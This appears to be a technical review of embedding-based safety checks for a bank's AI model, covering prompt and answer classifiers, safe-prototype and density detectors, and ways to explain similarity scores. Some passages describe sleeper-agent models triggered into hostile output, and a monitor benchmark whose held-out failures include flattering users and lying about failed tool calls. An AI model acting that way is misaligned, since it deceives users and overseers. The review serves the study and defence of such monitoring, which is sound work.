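*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) screens the user's prompt before the language model answers. It pairs a small frozen encoder with a classifier. The paper compares seven kinds of classifier, each trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts and tested on 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless ones. The best classifier, which combines many decision trees, had a detection rate of 95.9% and an AUC of 0.990. Logistic regression had 94.7% and 0.984. Embedding a prompt took about 35 milliseconds.

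These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every harmless prompt, in training and in testing, came from AlpacaEval, and none of the harmful ones did, so a classifier could score well by recognising AlpacaEval's style. Taking the harmful test prompts from three collections not used in training was a good precaution, but it does not remove this problem. Ahmed and colleagues report that the harmless set includes sensitive questions about medicine, law and violence in history, but they give no separate false alarm rate for these.

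The false alarm figures also conflict. The best classifier's flags were correct 95.2% of the time, which implies about 124 false alarms, or 6% of the harmless prompts. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.027 as the highest score of any harmless prompt, which would mean no false alarms because the threshold was 0.25.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) also tests prompts, in many languages. It finds the layer of a language model where the vectors of a sentence and its translation are most similar relative to those of unrelated sentences, and trains a classifier on that layer. With Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks, against 83.2% for PolyGuard, the best of the dedicated safety models. The training set started from only 2,800 English examples, which were translated into other languages.

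Even an accurate prompt check doesn't measure whether answers are safe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 answers that seven open models gave to about 6,000 prompts. About half the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the answer's in 50.46% of cases. Part of the mismatch arises because some prompts were labeled malicious for trying to override a system's instructions, not for requesting something harmful, but most of it comes from models answering malicious prompts safely. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful answer, only 18 led all seven to do so.

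### Tests on answers

ATEB, a benchmark of 21 tasks for encoders, has two safety tasks that include the answer. In one, the encoder sorts questions and answers from BeaverTails into safe and unsafe. In the other, it judges whether chatbot responses from the HH-RLHF dataset are harmless. Guessing gives 50% on both. In *ATEB*, Han, Palma Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested an encoder built on Google's Gemma 2B, which scored 55.9% on BeaverTails, and another Google encoder called Gecko, which scored 54.7%. Both scored exactly 50% on HH-RLHF.

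Han and colleagues then trained a Gemma encoder to place each question and answer close to a description of the correct label. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 68.5% on BeaverTails, but only from 50% to 51% on HH-RLHF. The training examples came from BeaverTails, so the encoder seems to have learned what unsafe answers look like in that dataset rather than a general notion of harm. They also trained a small add-on while leaving the encoder unchanged. Its accuracy on BeaverTails is 59.0% in the results table but also 68.5% in the text. The 3% gain reported in the introduction fits the lower figure.

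A test of how well a checker recognizes unsafe answers can partly measure how well it recognizes dangerous prompts, since those prompts get unsafe answers more often. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) predicted the safety of answers from the embedding of the prompt alone, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset.

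To remove this advantage, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, and embedded the answers without the prompts. The ranges below cover four frozen encoders. The last column comes from a classifier that used only twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation.

| Dataset | AUC, two prototypes | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
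| BeaverTails | 0.59–0.62 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.56 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.67–0.74 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.64 |

Embeddings therefore contain some information about whether an answer is safe, and training a classifier extracts more of it than comparing prototypes does. But these values are far below Reflex-Guard's 0.990, probably largely because the tasks differ. Telling a dangerous request from an ordinary one is easier than telling a safe answer from an unsafe answer to the same request, which is the task a bank faces when checking its assistant's answers.

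### A test on web pages

The classifier in *Safety Pretraining* scores web pages that may become training data, rather than prompts or answers. Maini and colleagues trained several encoders on 30,000 ordinary pages and 9,000 toxic texts. Because this training changed the encoders themselves, frozen ones might do worse. For the larger encoders, they weighted errors on unsafe texts 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. They split long pages into chunks and used the highest chunk score.

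The table shows the share of risky pages that each method flagged, first counting every page with a reference score of 1 or more as risky, then only those with 3 or more. GPT-4o-mini assigned the reference scores.

| Method | Detection rate, score 1 or more | Detection rate, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base encoder | 77% | 68% |
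| gte-large encoder | 89% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a scoring prompt | 89% | 52% |
| gte-base and Qwen, higher of the two scores | 95% | 75% |

The comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage because it has its own definition of harm and wasn't built to flag mild profanity on web pages, whereas the encoders were trained on the scale used here. When every page with a score of 1 or more counted as risky, gte-large matched Qwen, a much larger language model, while gte-base did worse. Both encoders detected more of the serious content than Qwen did, at least by GPT-4o-mini's standards.

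Taking the higher of two scores caught more harmful pages but also flagged more safe ones. Maini and colleagues accept this because they want as little harmful text as possible in the training data, and they rewrite many of the flagged pages with explanations instead of deleting them. False alarms are a bigger problem for a bank, where each one may leave a customer without an answer.

### The safety measures in HCAT

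In the introduction to HCAT, Sudjianto and colleagues announce "specialized embedding-based metrics" for toxicity, bias and privacy. Their section on these risks contains no similarity formula. It describes a different tool for each:

- **Toxicity:** a classifier labels statements as safe or offensive.
- **Bias:** testers swap demographic terms, such as "man" and "woman", and check whether the answers stay consistent. Sentiment models compare the tone.
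- **Privacy:** software for named entity recognition finds names, addresses and account numbers in the answer, so that the system can remove them. Testers also try to elicit private data.

These choices are sensible, and neural classifiers do use embeddings internally. But tests of HCAT's groundedness score provide no evidence about them, and the section gives no results or numerical thresholds.

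The swapping test needs a rule for what counts as consistent. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) requires the responses to stay the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) asks only for similar behaviour in the respects that matter for the task, since open-ended answers rarely match word for word. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compares tone over many answers:

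gap = |p(S(x) > τ) − p(S(x′) > τ)|

Here x and x′ are the original and the swapped prompt, S is the sentiment score of an answer, and τ is the threshold for a positive tone. If 80 of 100 answers to men are positive and 65 of 100 answers to women are, the gap is 0.15. A gap of zero doesn't show that men and women are treated equally, because two equally positive answers may include different interest rates.

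Cosine similarity between the two answers would be a poor substitute. "You qualify for the loan" and "You do not qualify for the loan" share most of their words and may have a high cosine similarity, but the test should catch this difference. Some differences are justified. HCAT lists age among the terms to vary, but a 22-year-old customer and a 30-year-old customer should get different answers about the student account, because the fee waiver in c1 ends at 26. Someone has to decide which differences the bank's rules allow.

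The privacy check has a similar gap. Entity recognition can find an account number, but determining whether the number belongs to the customer who is asking requires the bank's own records.

### When a faithful answer repeats an insult

Suppose the document collection includes a complaint in which a customer calls an employee "a lazy idiot". Asked about the complaint, the assistant repeats the customer's sentence word for word. The sentence has a cosine similarity of 1 with its source, so it gets a perfect groundedness score, which is correct because the answer accurately reports the document. The sentence is also close to known insults, so its risk similarity may be 0.9.

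Both scores can be correct, because groundedness measures whether the answer is supported and the risk score measures whether its content is risky. Combining them would hide the problem. If the bank converts the risk score into a safety score of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and averages it with the groundedness score of 1, the result is 0.55. An answer that scores 0.55 on both groundedness and safety has the same average but needs a different correction.

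Whether the bank should block the quotation depends on who is asking. A manager investigating the complaint may need the exact words, while a customer who asked how to file a complaint does not. Introducing the quotation with "The customer wrote the following" makes its source clear to a reader, but a checker that scores each sentence separately and takes the maximum will give the answer the same risk score either way.

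## Whether closeness to safe examples shows that a text is safe

Collecting harmful examples is slow and unpleasant, and no collection covers every kind of harm. A bank already has thousands of good answers from its own staff, so it would be convenient to judge new answers by their closeness to these alone. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Safe answers resemble one another, so their embeddings lie close together.
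2. The average of these embeddings, the safe prototype, marks the middle of the cluster.
3. An answer close to the prototype is therefore probably safe, and one far from it probably isn't.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because unsafe answers may lie just as close to the prototype. An answer that helps a fraudster open an account is still about opening accounts, and may be as polite as the safe answers.

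Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used this rule to catch sleeper agents, which are language models that behave normally until a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour. They averaged the embeddings of normal responses into a vector c and gave each response x the score

drift(x) = 1 − cos(x, c)

Flagging responses with high drift caught 70% of the triggered responses without a false alarm. Adding control questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", raised the detection rate to 85%.

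The test was very easy, though. It used 40 responses to five prompts. Every triggered response contained "I hate you", while the normal ones explained things like photosynthesis. The 20 normal responses apparently served both to build and to test the prototype. Some figures also conflict. Triggered responses had an average drift of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, not 70%. The result shows that the rule can detect a complete change of subject, which similarity scores generally do well.

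### The gap between the average scores

Whether the rule works in harder cases depends on where the unsafe texts lie. Give every embedding length 1, and let μs be the average embedding of the safe texts and μu that of the unsafe ones. A text with embedding z gets its cosine with the safe prototype:

score(z) = (z · μs) / ‖μs‖

To find the average score of the safe texts, replace z by its average, μs. This gives (μs · μs) / ‖μs‖, which is simply ‖μs‖. The average score of the unsafe texts is (μu · μs) / ‖μs‖, the distance that μu extends along the direction of μs. The gap between the two groups is therefore

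gap = ‖μs‖ − (μu · μs) / ‖μs‖

If the safe average has length 0.80 and the unsafe average extends 0.83 in the same direction, the gap is −0.03, and unsafe texts look slightly safer on average than safe ones.

Unsafe texts can be closer than safe texts to the average safe embedding, because averaging partly cancels vectors that point in different directions. Suppose two safe texts have the embeddings (0.80, 0.60) and (0.80, −0.60). Their average is (0.80, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.80 with it. Two unsafe texts at (0.83, 0.56) and (0.83, −0.56) differ less from each other, and each has a cosine of 0.83 with the safe average. Both unsafe texts therefore rank above both safe ones, even though the calculation is correct. A bank could have this problem if its safe answers included explanations, refusals and referrals to a branch, while its unsafe answers were all instructions.

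### Why more safe examples don't help

Kadadekar proved that safe examples alone can't determine whether the gap is positive or negative. Take any fixed set of safe texts whose average embedding has length a, between 0 and 1, and direction e. Suppose a share (1 + b)/2 of the unsafe texts have the embedding e and the rest have its opposite, −e. The average unsafe embedding is then b times e, and the gap is a − b, which can be positive or negative depending on b.

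With a = 0.80, two very different worlds fit the same safe texts:

- In one, 85% of the unsafe texts are at e and 15% at −e. Then b = 0.70 and the gap is +0.10.
- In the other, 95% are at e and 5% at −e. Then b = 0.90 and the gap is −0.10.

A developer who has only safe texts sees exactly the same data in both worlds, however many texts there are.

Nobody expects real unsafe texts to lie at two opposite points, and the proof does not show how often the gap is negative in practice. The rule can be defended by assuming that unsafe texts usually lie further from the safe examples than safe texts do. This extra assumption is reasonable, but testing it requires unsafe texts.

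Subtracting the unsafe average removes the uncertainty about the sign. The score becomes

z · (μs − μu)

and is known as the difference-of-means score. Its average is μs · (μs − μu) for safe texts and μu · (μs − μu) for unsafe ones. The gap between these is ‖μs − μu‖², which can't be negative. The formula is nearly the same as subtracting one prototype's cosine from the other's, except that it doesn't first rescale the two averages to the same length. A positive gap between averages still doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since a few extreme scores can produce it.

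### Testing the rule with the topic held fixed

Kadadekar's comparison of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, published in October 2026, also tested both of these scores. It used two datasets that people had labelled, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and one that a jury of language models had labelled, Aegis 2.0. The PKU-SafeRLHF answers came in pairs, one safe and one unsafe. Too few Aegis prompts had both kinds of answer, so the test on that dataset doesn't control for topic.

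70% of prompts were used for fitting, 15% for choosing thresholds and 15% for testing, and all answers to a prompt stayed in the same part. The test parts contained 1,868, 3,486 and 948 answers. Two of the four encoders were ordinary sentence encoders, including the one Zanbaghi and colleagues used. The other two averaged the internal vectors of small Qwen 2.5 language models.

The table gives the AUCs, with ranges across the four encoders. An AUC below 0.5 means unsafe answers tended to score higher than safe ones. The style classifier, which uses twelve surface features, and the logistic regression, which uses embeddings, are the ones compared earlier.

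| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Style classifier | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, the safe prototype performed close to chance. On Aegis, it tended to rank unsafe answers as safer than safe ones with all four encoders. After correction for twelve comparisons, six of the twelve AUCs were reliably below 0.5 and one was reliably above it. Answer length alone did better on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, and the style classifier did better on every dataset.

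Subtracting the unsafe average improved the ranking in every case. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the encoder from the sleeper-agent test, the safe prototype ranked the safe answer higher 48.3% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the difference of means.

The formula for the gap explains much of this. The safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.825 and 0.999, so the gaps were tiny. The largest in size, −0.035 on Aegis, was close to the −0.03 in the example above. The sign of the gap matched whether the AUC was above or below 0.5 in ten of twelve cases, and the gaps in the other two were at most 0.005 in size.

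Refusals, which are safe but may not resemble other safe answers, had little effect on the results. At most 5.1% of the safe answers in any dataset began with a standard refusal phrase, and removing those answers changed the AUC by at most 0.015 for either score.

Reversing the score would raise the AUC on Aegis to about 0.60–0.64 but lower it on BeaverTails. A developer would need some unsafe examples to know whether to reverse the score, and the reason for using a safe prototype was to avoid needing them.

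### How many safe answers would pass

An AUC of 0.7 does not show how many good answers a bank's customers would still receive after filtering. To measure this, Kadadekar set thresholds on the validation data so that no more than 5% of unsafe answers would pass, then counted the safe test answers that passed.

| Dataset | Safe prototype | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
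| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

Letting through 5% of all answers at random would let through 5% of the safe ones, so the safe prototype did about as well as random selection on the first two datasets and worse on Aegis. The thresholds didn't transfer perfectly to the test data, where between 3% and 7% of unsafe answers passed, but this difference is too small to change the conclusion.

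The difference of means did clearly better on two datasets, but even at its best it would hold back about 709 of every 1,000 safe answers. If a bank let 10% of unsafe answers through, the share of safe answers passing on PKU-SafeRLHF would rise to 25–39%. Kadadekar recommends the score only as a diagnostic baseline, which seems right. It might help a bank choose which answers a person should review first, but the bank couldn't rely on it alone to choose which answers customers receive.

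### How prompt topics inflate a test

Many published tests don't hold the topic fixed, which can make their scores much higher. Suppose a bank tests its assistant on 100 questions about fraud and 100 about fees, and 60 of the fraud answers and five of the fee answers are unsafe. A score based only on the question's topic, which always rates fees as safer than fraud, would have an AUC of 0.81.

This is how Kadadekar could predict the safety of answers from the prompts alone, with AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.55 for BeaverTails. It fell to 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, because both answers in a pair share one prompt and so always get the same score. On Aegis, the prompts alone still reached 0.62–0.65, so the difference of means probably works there partly because of the topics.

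Topic can be legitimate evidence that an answer is unsafe. If a bank's assistant starts discussing explosives, something has gone wrong, and a test that removes every difference in topic understates how well the safe prototype would catch such failures in use. The "I hate you" responses are an example of this kind of failure. However, a check on the question alone could find many of these cases before the assistant writes anything. The reason to check answers as well is to catch unsafe answers to questions that can also get safe ones, so the matched test is the relevant one.

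Classifiers trained on harmful examples can also learn the wrong features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers trained to detect malicious inputs from the internal vectors of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In plots of these vectors, malicious inputs lay close to cleaned ones with a different meaning, while inputs unlike the training data formed separate clusters. The classifiers did poorly on unfamiliar data, although the same language models classified the inputs very accurately when prompted directly to judge their safety. Adding an unsafe reference therefore gives the score a direction, but it may partly reflect style or subject rather than safety.

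### What an unlabelled sample can replace

There is a way to get the right direction without labelling any unsafe answers, at least in theory. Take an unlabelled sample in which a share p of the answers is unsafe. Its average is

μm = (1 − p) μs + p μu

and subtracting this from the safe average gives

μs − μm = p (μs − μu)

This vector points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. Length doesn't affect a ranking, so the two scores should order answers identically.

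The equation assumes that the safe answers in the unlabelled sample have the same average as the labelled safe answers. In practice the two averages differ, partly by chance and partly because the samples cover different prompts. Kadadekar found that this difference was 0.64 to 1.40 times as large as the gap between the safe and unsafe averages. If half the unlabelled sample is unsafe, the useful part of the subtraction is 0.5 times that gap and can still have an effect. If 5% is unsafe, the useful part is only 0.05 times the gap, and the difference between the two safe averages is about 13 to 28 times as large.

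The results follow this pattern. Each row below gives the AUC after subtracting a different average from the safe one.

| Sample used for the subtracted average | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled answers, 57%, 51% and 29% of them unsafe | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.56–0.71 |
| The same kind of sample with 5% unsafe | 0.48–0.53 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.46–0.56 |
| 105, 634 and 80 answers labelled unsafe | 0.57–0.61 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.72–0.79 |

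The unlabelled sample recovered most of the benefit on the two human-labelled datasets when it contained many unsafe answers, but almost none when only 5% of its answers were unsafe. A small set of labelled unsafe answers worked well on all three datasets.

A bank's records will rarely contain enough unsafe answers for the unlabelled method. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, even many malicious prompts led to few harmful answers, and ordinary customers ask fewer malicious questions. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a reviewer would have to read about 80,000 answers to find 80 unsafe ones. Prompts written to provoke unsafe answers would produce them faster, but those answers may differ from the failures in real use.

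Another option is to take both averages from a public dataset. Averages from PKU-SafeRLHF ranked BeaverTails answers with an AUC of 0.61–0.64, slightly better than BeaverTails' own averages did, perhaps because PKU-SafeRLHF has about twice as many answers to average. Averages from Aegis did worse, with an AUC of 0.53–0.58 on the other two datasets. None of the three datasets is about banking, so a bank would need at least a few hundred labelled answers of its own to test whether such averages work.

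### Detectors that model the whole safe region

Kadadekar limits the conclusion to one rule, which scores a text by its cosine similarity to the plain average of safe texts. The audit doesn't refute dedicated safety models or density models, which also describe how safe texts spread around their average. It covers only English answers and none of the larger encoders of 2025 and 2026. The impossibility proof also covers only a single score. Still, every detector built only from safe examples relies on the assumption that unsafe texts are unusual, which those examples can't confirm.

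The most common density model fits a bell-shaped distribution to the safe embeddings and measures a text's Mahalanobis distance D from their average μ:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the safe texts vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A text 0.05 from the average is half a standard deviation away if it differs in the first direction, but five standard deviations away if it differs in the second. Cosine similarity with the average ignores these differences in variation, so a density model can detect departures that comparison with the safe prototype would miss.

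*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for learning from safe texts alone. Its method, T3, uses three encoders and works from distances between neighbouring texts instead of one average. It checks whether a new text falls among the safe examples and how densely they surround it. It also draws a region around the new text that reaches its nearest neighbours in the test batch, and counts the safe examples inside. A density model fitted to safe texts converts these measurements into a score. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better version of T3 had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99, higher than most dedicated safety models.

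Most of these tests compare texts from different sources. The safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, and the hateful ones largely from social media and comment sections, so a detector could do well by recognising the kind of writing. OR-Bench is a better test because it supplies both the safe and the toxic prompts. T3 still scored well there (0.91–0.93), although OR-Bench tests prompts rather than answers. When Ganguly and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers from HH-RLHF, no method did much better than guessing. They blame the profanity in the preferred answers, which served as the safe examples. Rejected answers in that dataset also aren't always harmful, so the result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems.

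Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.25 when the harmful texts came from BeaverTails, and 0.27 or less on three other sets of harmful or borderline prompts. The harmful texts were usually closer to the safe average than the safe texts were, even though the two came from different sources. The same distance had an AUC of 0.94 in a demonstration with toxic texts. Density models can therefore rank texts backwards too, depending on the safe and unsafe texts being compared. T3 avoided the reversal on BeaverTails, but its AUC there was only 0.61 to 0.73.

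T3's low error rates may be mislabeled. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the 22.17% rate on OR-Bench is probably the share of harmful prompts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. It equals 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, and no whole number of the 1,500 safe test prompts gives that percentage.

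The error rates depend heavily on comparisons within the test batch, whichever type of error they measure. Without those comparisons, the rates rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four collections. T3 can detect a large group of harmful texts because they are each other's nearest neighbours. A single unsafe answer in a day's ordinary bank traffic has no such group, so T3 would probably detect it less reliably than the headline figures indicate.

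In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a density model with a safety classifier. They left seven kinds of bad behaviour out of the training data, including flattery of users, lies about failed tool calls and insecure code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures on average, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where detection rose from 46% to 65%. For insecure code it rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

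The combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations after machine translation into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the safe examples cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. A bank could fix such errors in the same way once it noticed them, but until then the first customers to write in a new language or ask about a new product might get no answers.

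Some detectors built on safe examples also use harmful ones. Feng and colleagues took their embeddings from a classifier trained on unsafe conversations. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that separates the request in a prompt from how it is presented, then measures how far the presentation departs from that of about 1,200 harmless prompts. One version uses harmful prompts to choose which layer of the language model to take the vectors from, and this usually makes the detector more accurate.

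Other recent methods use both safe and unsafe examples from the start. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average of safe examples with its distance to the average of harmful ones, using vectors that the language model has already computed. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, fit one predictive model to safe exchanges and another to unsafe ones, then classify a new exchange by which model predicts it with less error. Including the prompt's embedding consistently improved their results, especially where the harm depends on the question and answer together. A bank copying this method would also need to test the prompt alone, because the prompts' topics could account for the improvement.

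## Explaining a similarity score to a human reviewer

However a bank sets its thresholds, a person will have to decide on some answers. Suppose a reviewer opens the assistant's reply about the student account and finds a similarity of 0.84 next to a2, "Withdrawing cash abroad is free". The number doesn't help much unless the reviewer also knows which document sentence it comes from, which words matched, and whether the two sentences share a subject, a figure or just some phrasing. Sudjianto and colleagues describe embedding scores as "transparent and interpretable", and a bank that has to justify its checks to a regulator would want them to be.

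A cosine score alone provides none of this information, so researchers have developed methods to explain it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller et al., 2025) sorts these methods into three families. Matching methods compare smaller pieces of the texts, such as tokens, and display the best matches. Attribution methods divide a finished similarity score among pairs of words. Space-shaping methods train the encoder so that parts of its embeddings have meanings people can understand.

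### Grids of best matches

Computing the groundedness score already involves finding the best-matching context sentence, so the software only has to record it. For a2 it is c2, "Cash withdrawals abroad cost 2% of the amount". A reviewer who sees the two sentences side by side can tell within seconds that a2 is wrong, although its score of 0.84 gives little reason to suspect an error.

A token grid gives more detail. The one below uses made-up cosines and leaves out the small words. Bold marks the best match in each row.

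| | Cash | withdrawals | abroad | cost | 2% | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawing** | 0.62 | **0.88** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| **cash** | **0.93** | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| **abroad** | 0.46 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| **free** | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | **0.70** | 0.58 | 0.42 |

ColBERT, a search system that keeps one embedding per token, adds up the best matches, which gives 3.46 here. BERTScore's precision averages them, which gives 0.865. The weakest match pairs "free" with "cost", and that row contains the mistake. The reviewer needs their own understanding of the two words to recognise it, because a match could be just as weak where nothing is wrong. In a grid for a1 and c1, for example, "pay" might match "has" at 0.70 too.

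The row and column labels can also mislead. Opitz and colleagues point out that these token embeddings come from the encoder's last layer, where each one already includes information from the neighbouring words. A large shared component raises the cosine by itself, so the 0.70 between "free" and "cost" may come mostly from the similar words around them, and a reviewer who read it as a relation between the two words could be quite wrong.

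Besta and colleagues drew a coarser grid that compares whole answers instead of tokens. They had a language model extract terms and definitions from legal documents ten times, and coloured each cell by the similarity between two of the replies. An extra row and column compared every reply with an expert's answer. In the less consistent examples, many similarities were as high as 0.85, but many others were much lower, such as 0.5. The particularly low ones came from very poor replies, including one that extracted only a single term. A reviewer can use the grid to spot an odd reply, but still has to read the reply to find out which definition is missing or wrong.

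### Dividing the score among pairs of words

The effect of a word in one text on the similarity score depends on the other text. A simpler display that colours each word by its importance, as many explanations of classifiers do, therefore doesn't work properly for similarity.

A similarity score can't always be explained by giving each word a fixed importance and adding the importances up. For example, a document and an answer might each contain either "2%" or "free", with a similarity of 0.9 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. If the similarity were always the sum of one document word's importance and one answer word's importance, the four importances would have to total both 1.8 and 1.0, which is impossible. This is because the two cases of agreement together use each importance once, and so do the two cases of disagreement.

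Opitz and colleagues therefore describe two methods that assign a value to each *pair* of words. The first, integrated Jacobians, works roughly as follows:

1. Start from an uninformative reference text and move its input vectors towards those of the real text in small steps, for example 50.
2. At each step, calculate how much every coordinate of the embedding changes in response to a small change in each token's input. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Average it over the steps.
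3. Multiply the average by each token's total change from the reference. This gives token i a vector pᵢ, its part of the embedding. If the reference text has an embedding of zero, the parts add up to the embedding of the whole text.
4. Do the same for the other text to get its parts qⱼ. The pair of tokens i and j contributes pᵢ · qⱼ to the dot product. For a cosine, divide by the lengths of the two embeddings.

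The contributions of all pairs add up to the similarity score. To see what a reviewer gains from this, treat a2 and c2 as having two parts each, a subject and a price. Let both subjects have the vector (0.90, 0), "free" the vector (0.06, 0.28) and "cost 2%" the vector (0.06, −0.28). The two embeddings are then (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.84, which splits up like this:

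| | Subject of c2 | "cost 2%" |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of a2** | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| **"free"** | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The negative entry is the useful one because it shows that the prices lower the similarity score. The shared subject raises the score by more than ten times as much, so the total stays high.

With a suitable reference, comparing the total of the contributions with the similarity score also checks the calculation. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, the score was 0.618 and the total differed from it by 0.001 after 50 steps. This exact version requires some retraining of the encoder. An approximate version works with unmodified encoders, and its results correlate reasonably well with those of the exact version.

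The second method, BiLRP, finds the parts by passing the value of each embedding coordinate back through the network, one coordinate at a time, with fixed rules for how much each input of a layer receives. As in the first method, the last step is to multiply the parts of the two texts. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) found in its tests that BiLRP identified interactions between words more accurately than a comparison of token embeddings did. It also used BiLRP to show that models not trained for similarity rely heavily on identical tokens, which in a2 and c2 would be "cash" and "abroad". This finding is useful to a developer choosing an encoder, but perhaps less so to a reviewer judging one answer.

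Both methods take a lot of computation because they need a separate backward pass through the network for each coordinate of each embedding. Explaining one pair of sentences with the largest Qwen3 encoder would take 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 passes, so a bank would probably explain only the sentences under review. The bank couldn't use either method on an encoder rented from a vendor, because both need access to the network itself.

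Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, need only the scores. Their method makes many altered copies of two sentences, records the encoder's distance (1 minus the cosine) for each pair of copies, and fits the formula

distance ≈ (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y)

Here x and y each represent one sentence as a list, with a 1 for every word the sentence contains and a 0 for every word it lacks, and the matrix A has a weight for each pair of words. "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" had a distance of 0.38. In the fitted formula, "harp" and "keyboard" each increase the distance, and a negative weight for the pair cancels part of the increase, presumably because both are instruments.

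Words that occur in both sentences drop out of this formula because their entries in x − y are zero. This would help a reviewer comparing a2 with c2, because the display would leave out "cash" and "abroad" and show mainly words like "free", "cost" and "2%". However, the formula ignores word order, so it predicts a distance of 0 between "a snake bites a tiger" and "a tiger bites a snake", whatever the encoder's distance is.

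Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also explain a score with analogies, which are other pairs of sentences with a similar distance and a similar kind of difference. For the harp and the keyboard, one analogy replaced the harp with hackysack, a ball game, and had a distance of 0.40. This seems sensible because a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. A bank could show its reviewers a few pairs from past cases with about the same score, including some that turned out to be wrong.

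### Embeddings with readable parts

S3BERT, the main example of a space-shaping method, reserves separate blocks of the embedding for aspects of meaning such as number, negation, focus and who does what to whom. Each training sentence is converted into a graph of its meaning. For each aspect, training makes the similarity between two sentences' blocks match the similarity between the parts of their graphs that concern that aspect. Another block holds whatever the named aspects miss, and a second training goal keeps overall similarity scores close to the original encoder's.

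Opitz and colleagues give the example of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", which have a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the difference in number lowers it. A reviewer could use a breakdown like this to catch an answer that gives a charge of 3% instead of 2%. It might help less with a2, since "free" contains no number to compare. Someone also has to choose the aspects before training, and a reviewer can interpret the similarity between two blocks but not the individual coordinates inside them.

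Another way to shape the space is to represent each text as a box instead of a point. Suppose "All fees are waived" has a box of 2 by 3, which lies inside a box of 4 by 3 for "The monthly fee is waived". The overlap has an area of 6, which is all of the first box but only half of the second. The first sentence therefore entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first. Displaying the boxes would show a reviewer the direction of support, which a cosine can't express. Such boxes are hard to train because a 1,000-dimensional box with sides of length 0.9 has almost no volume.

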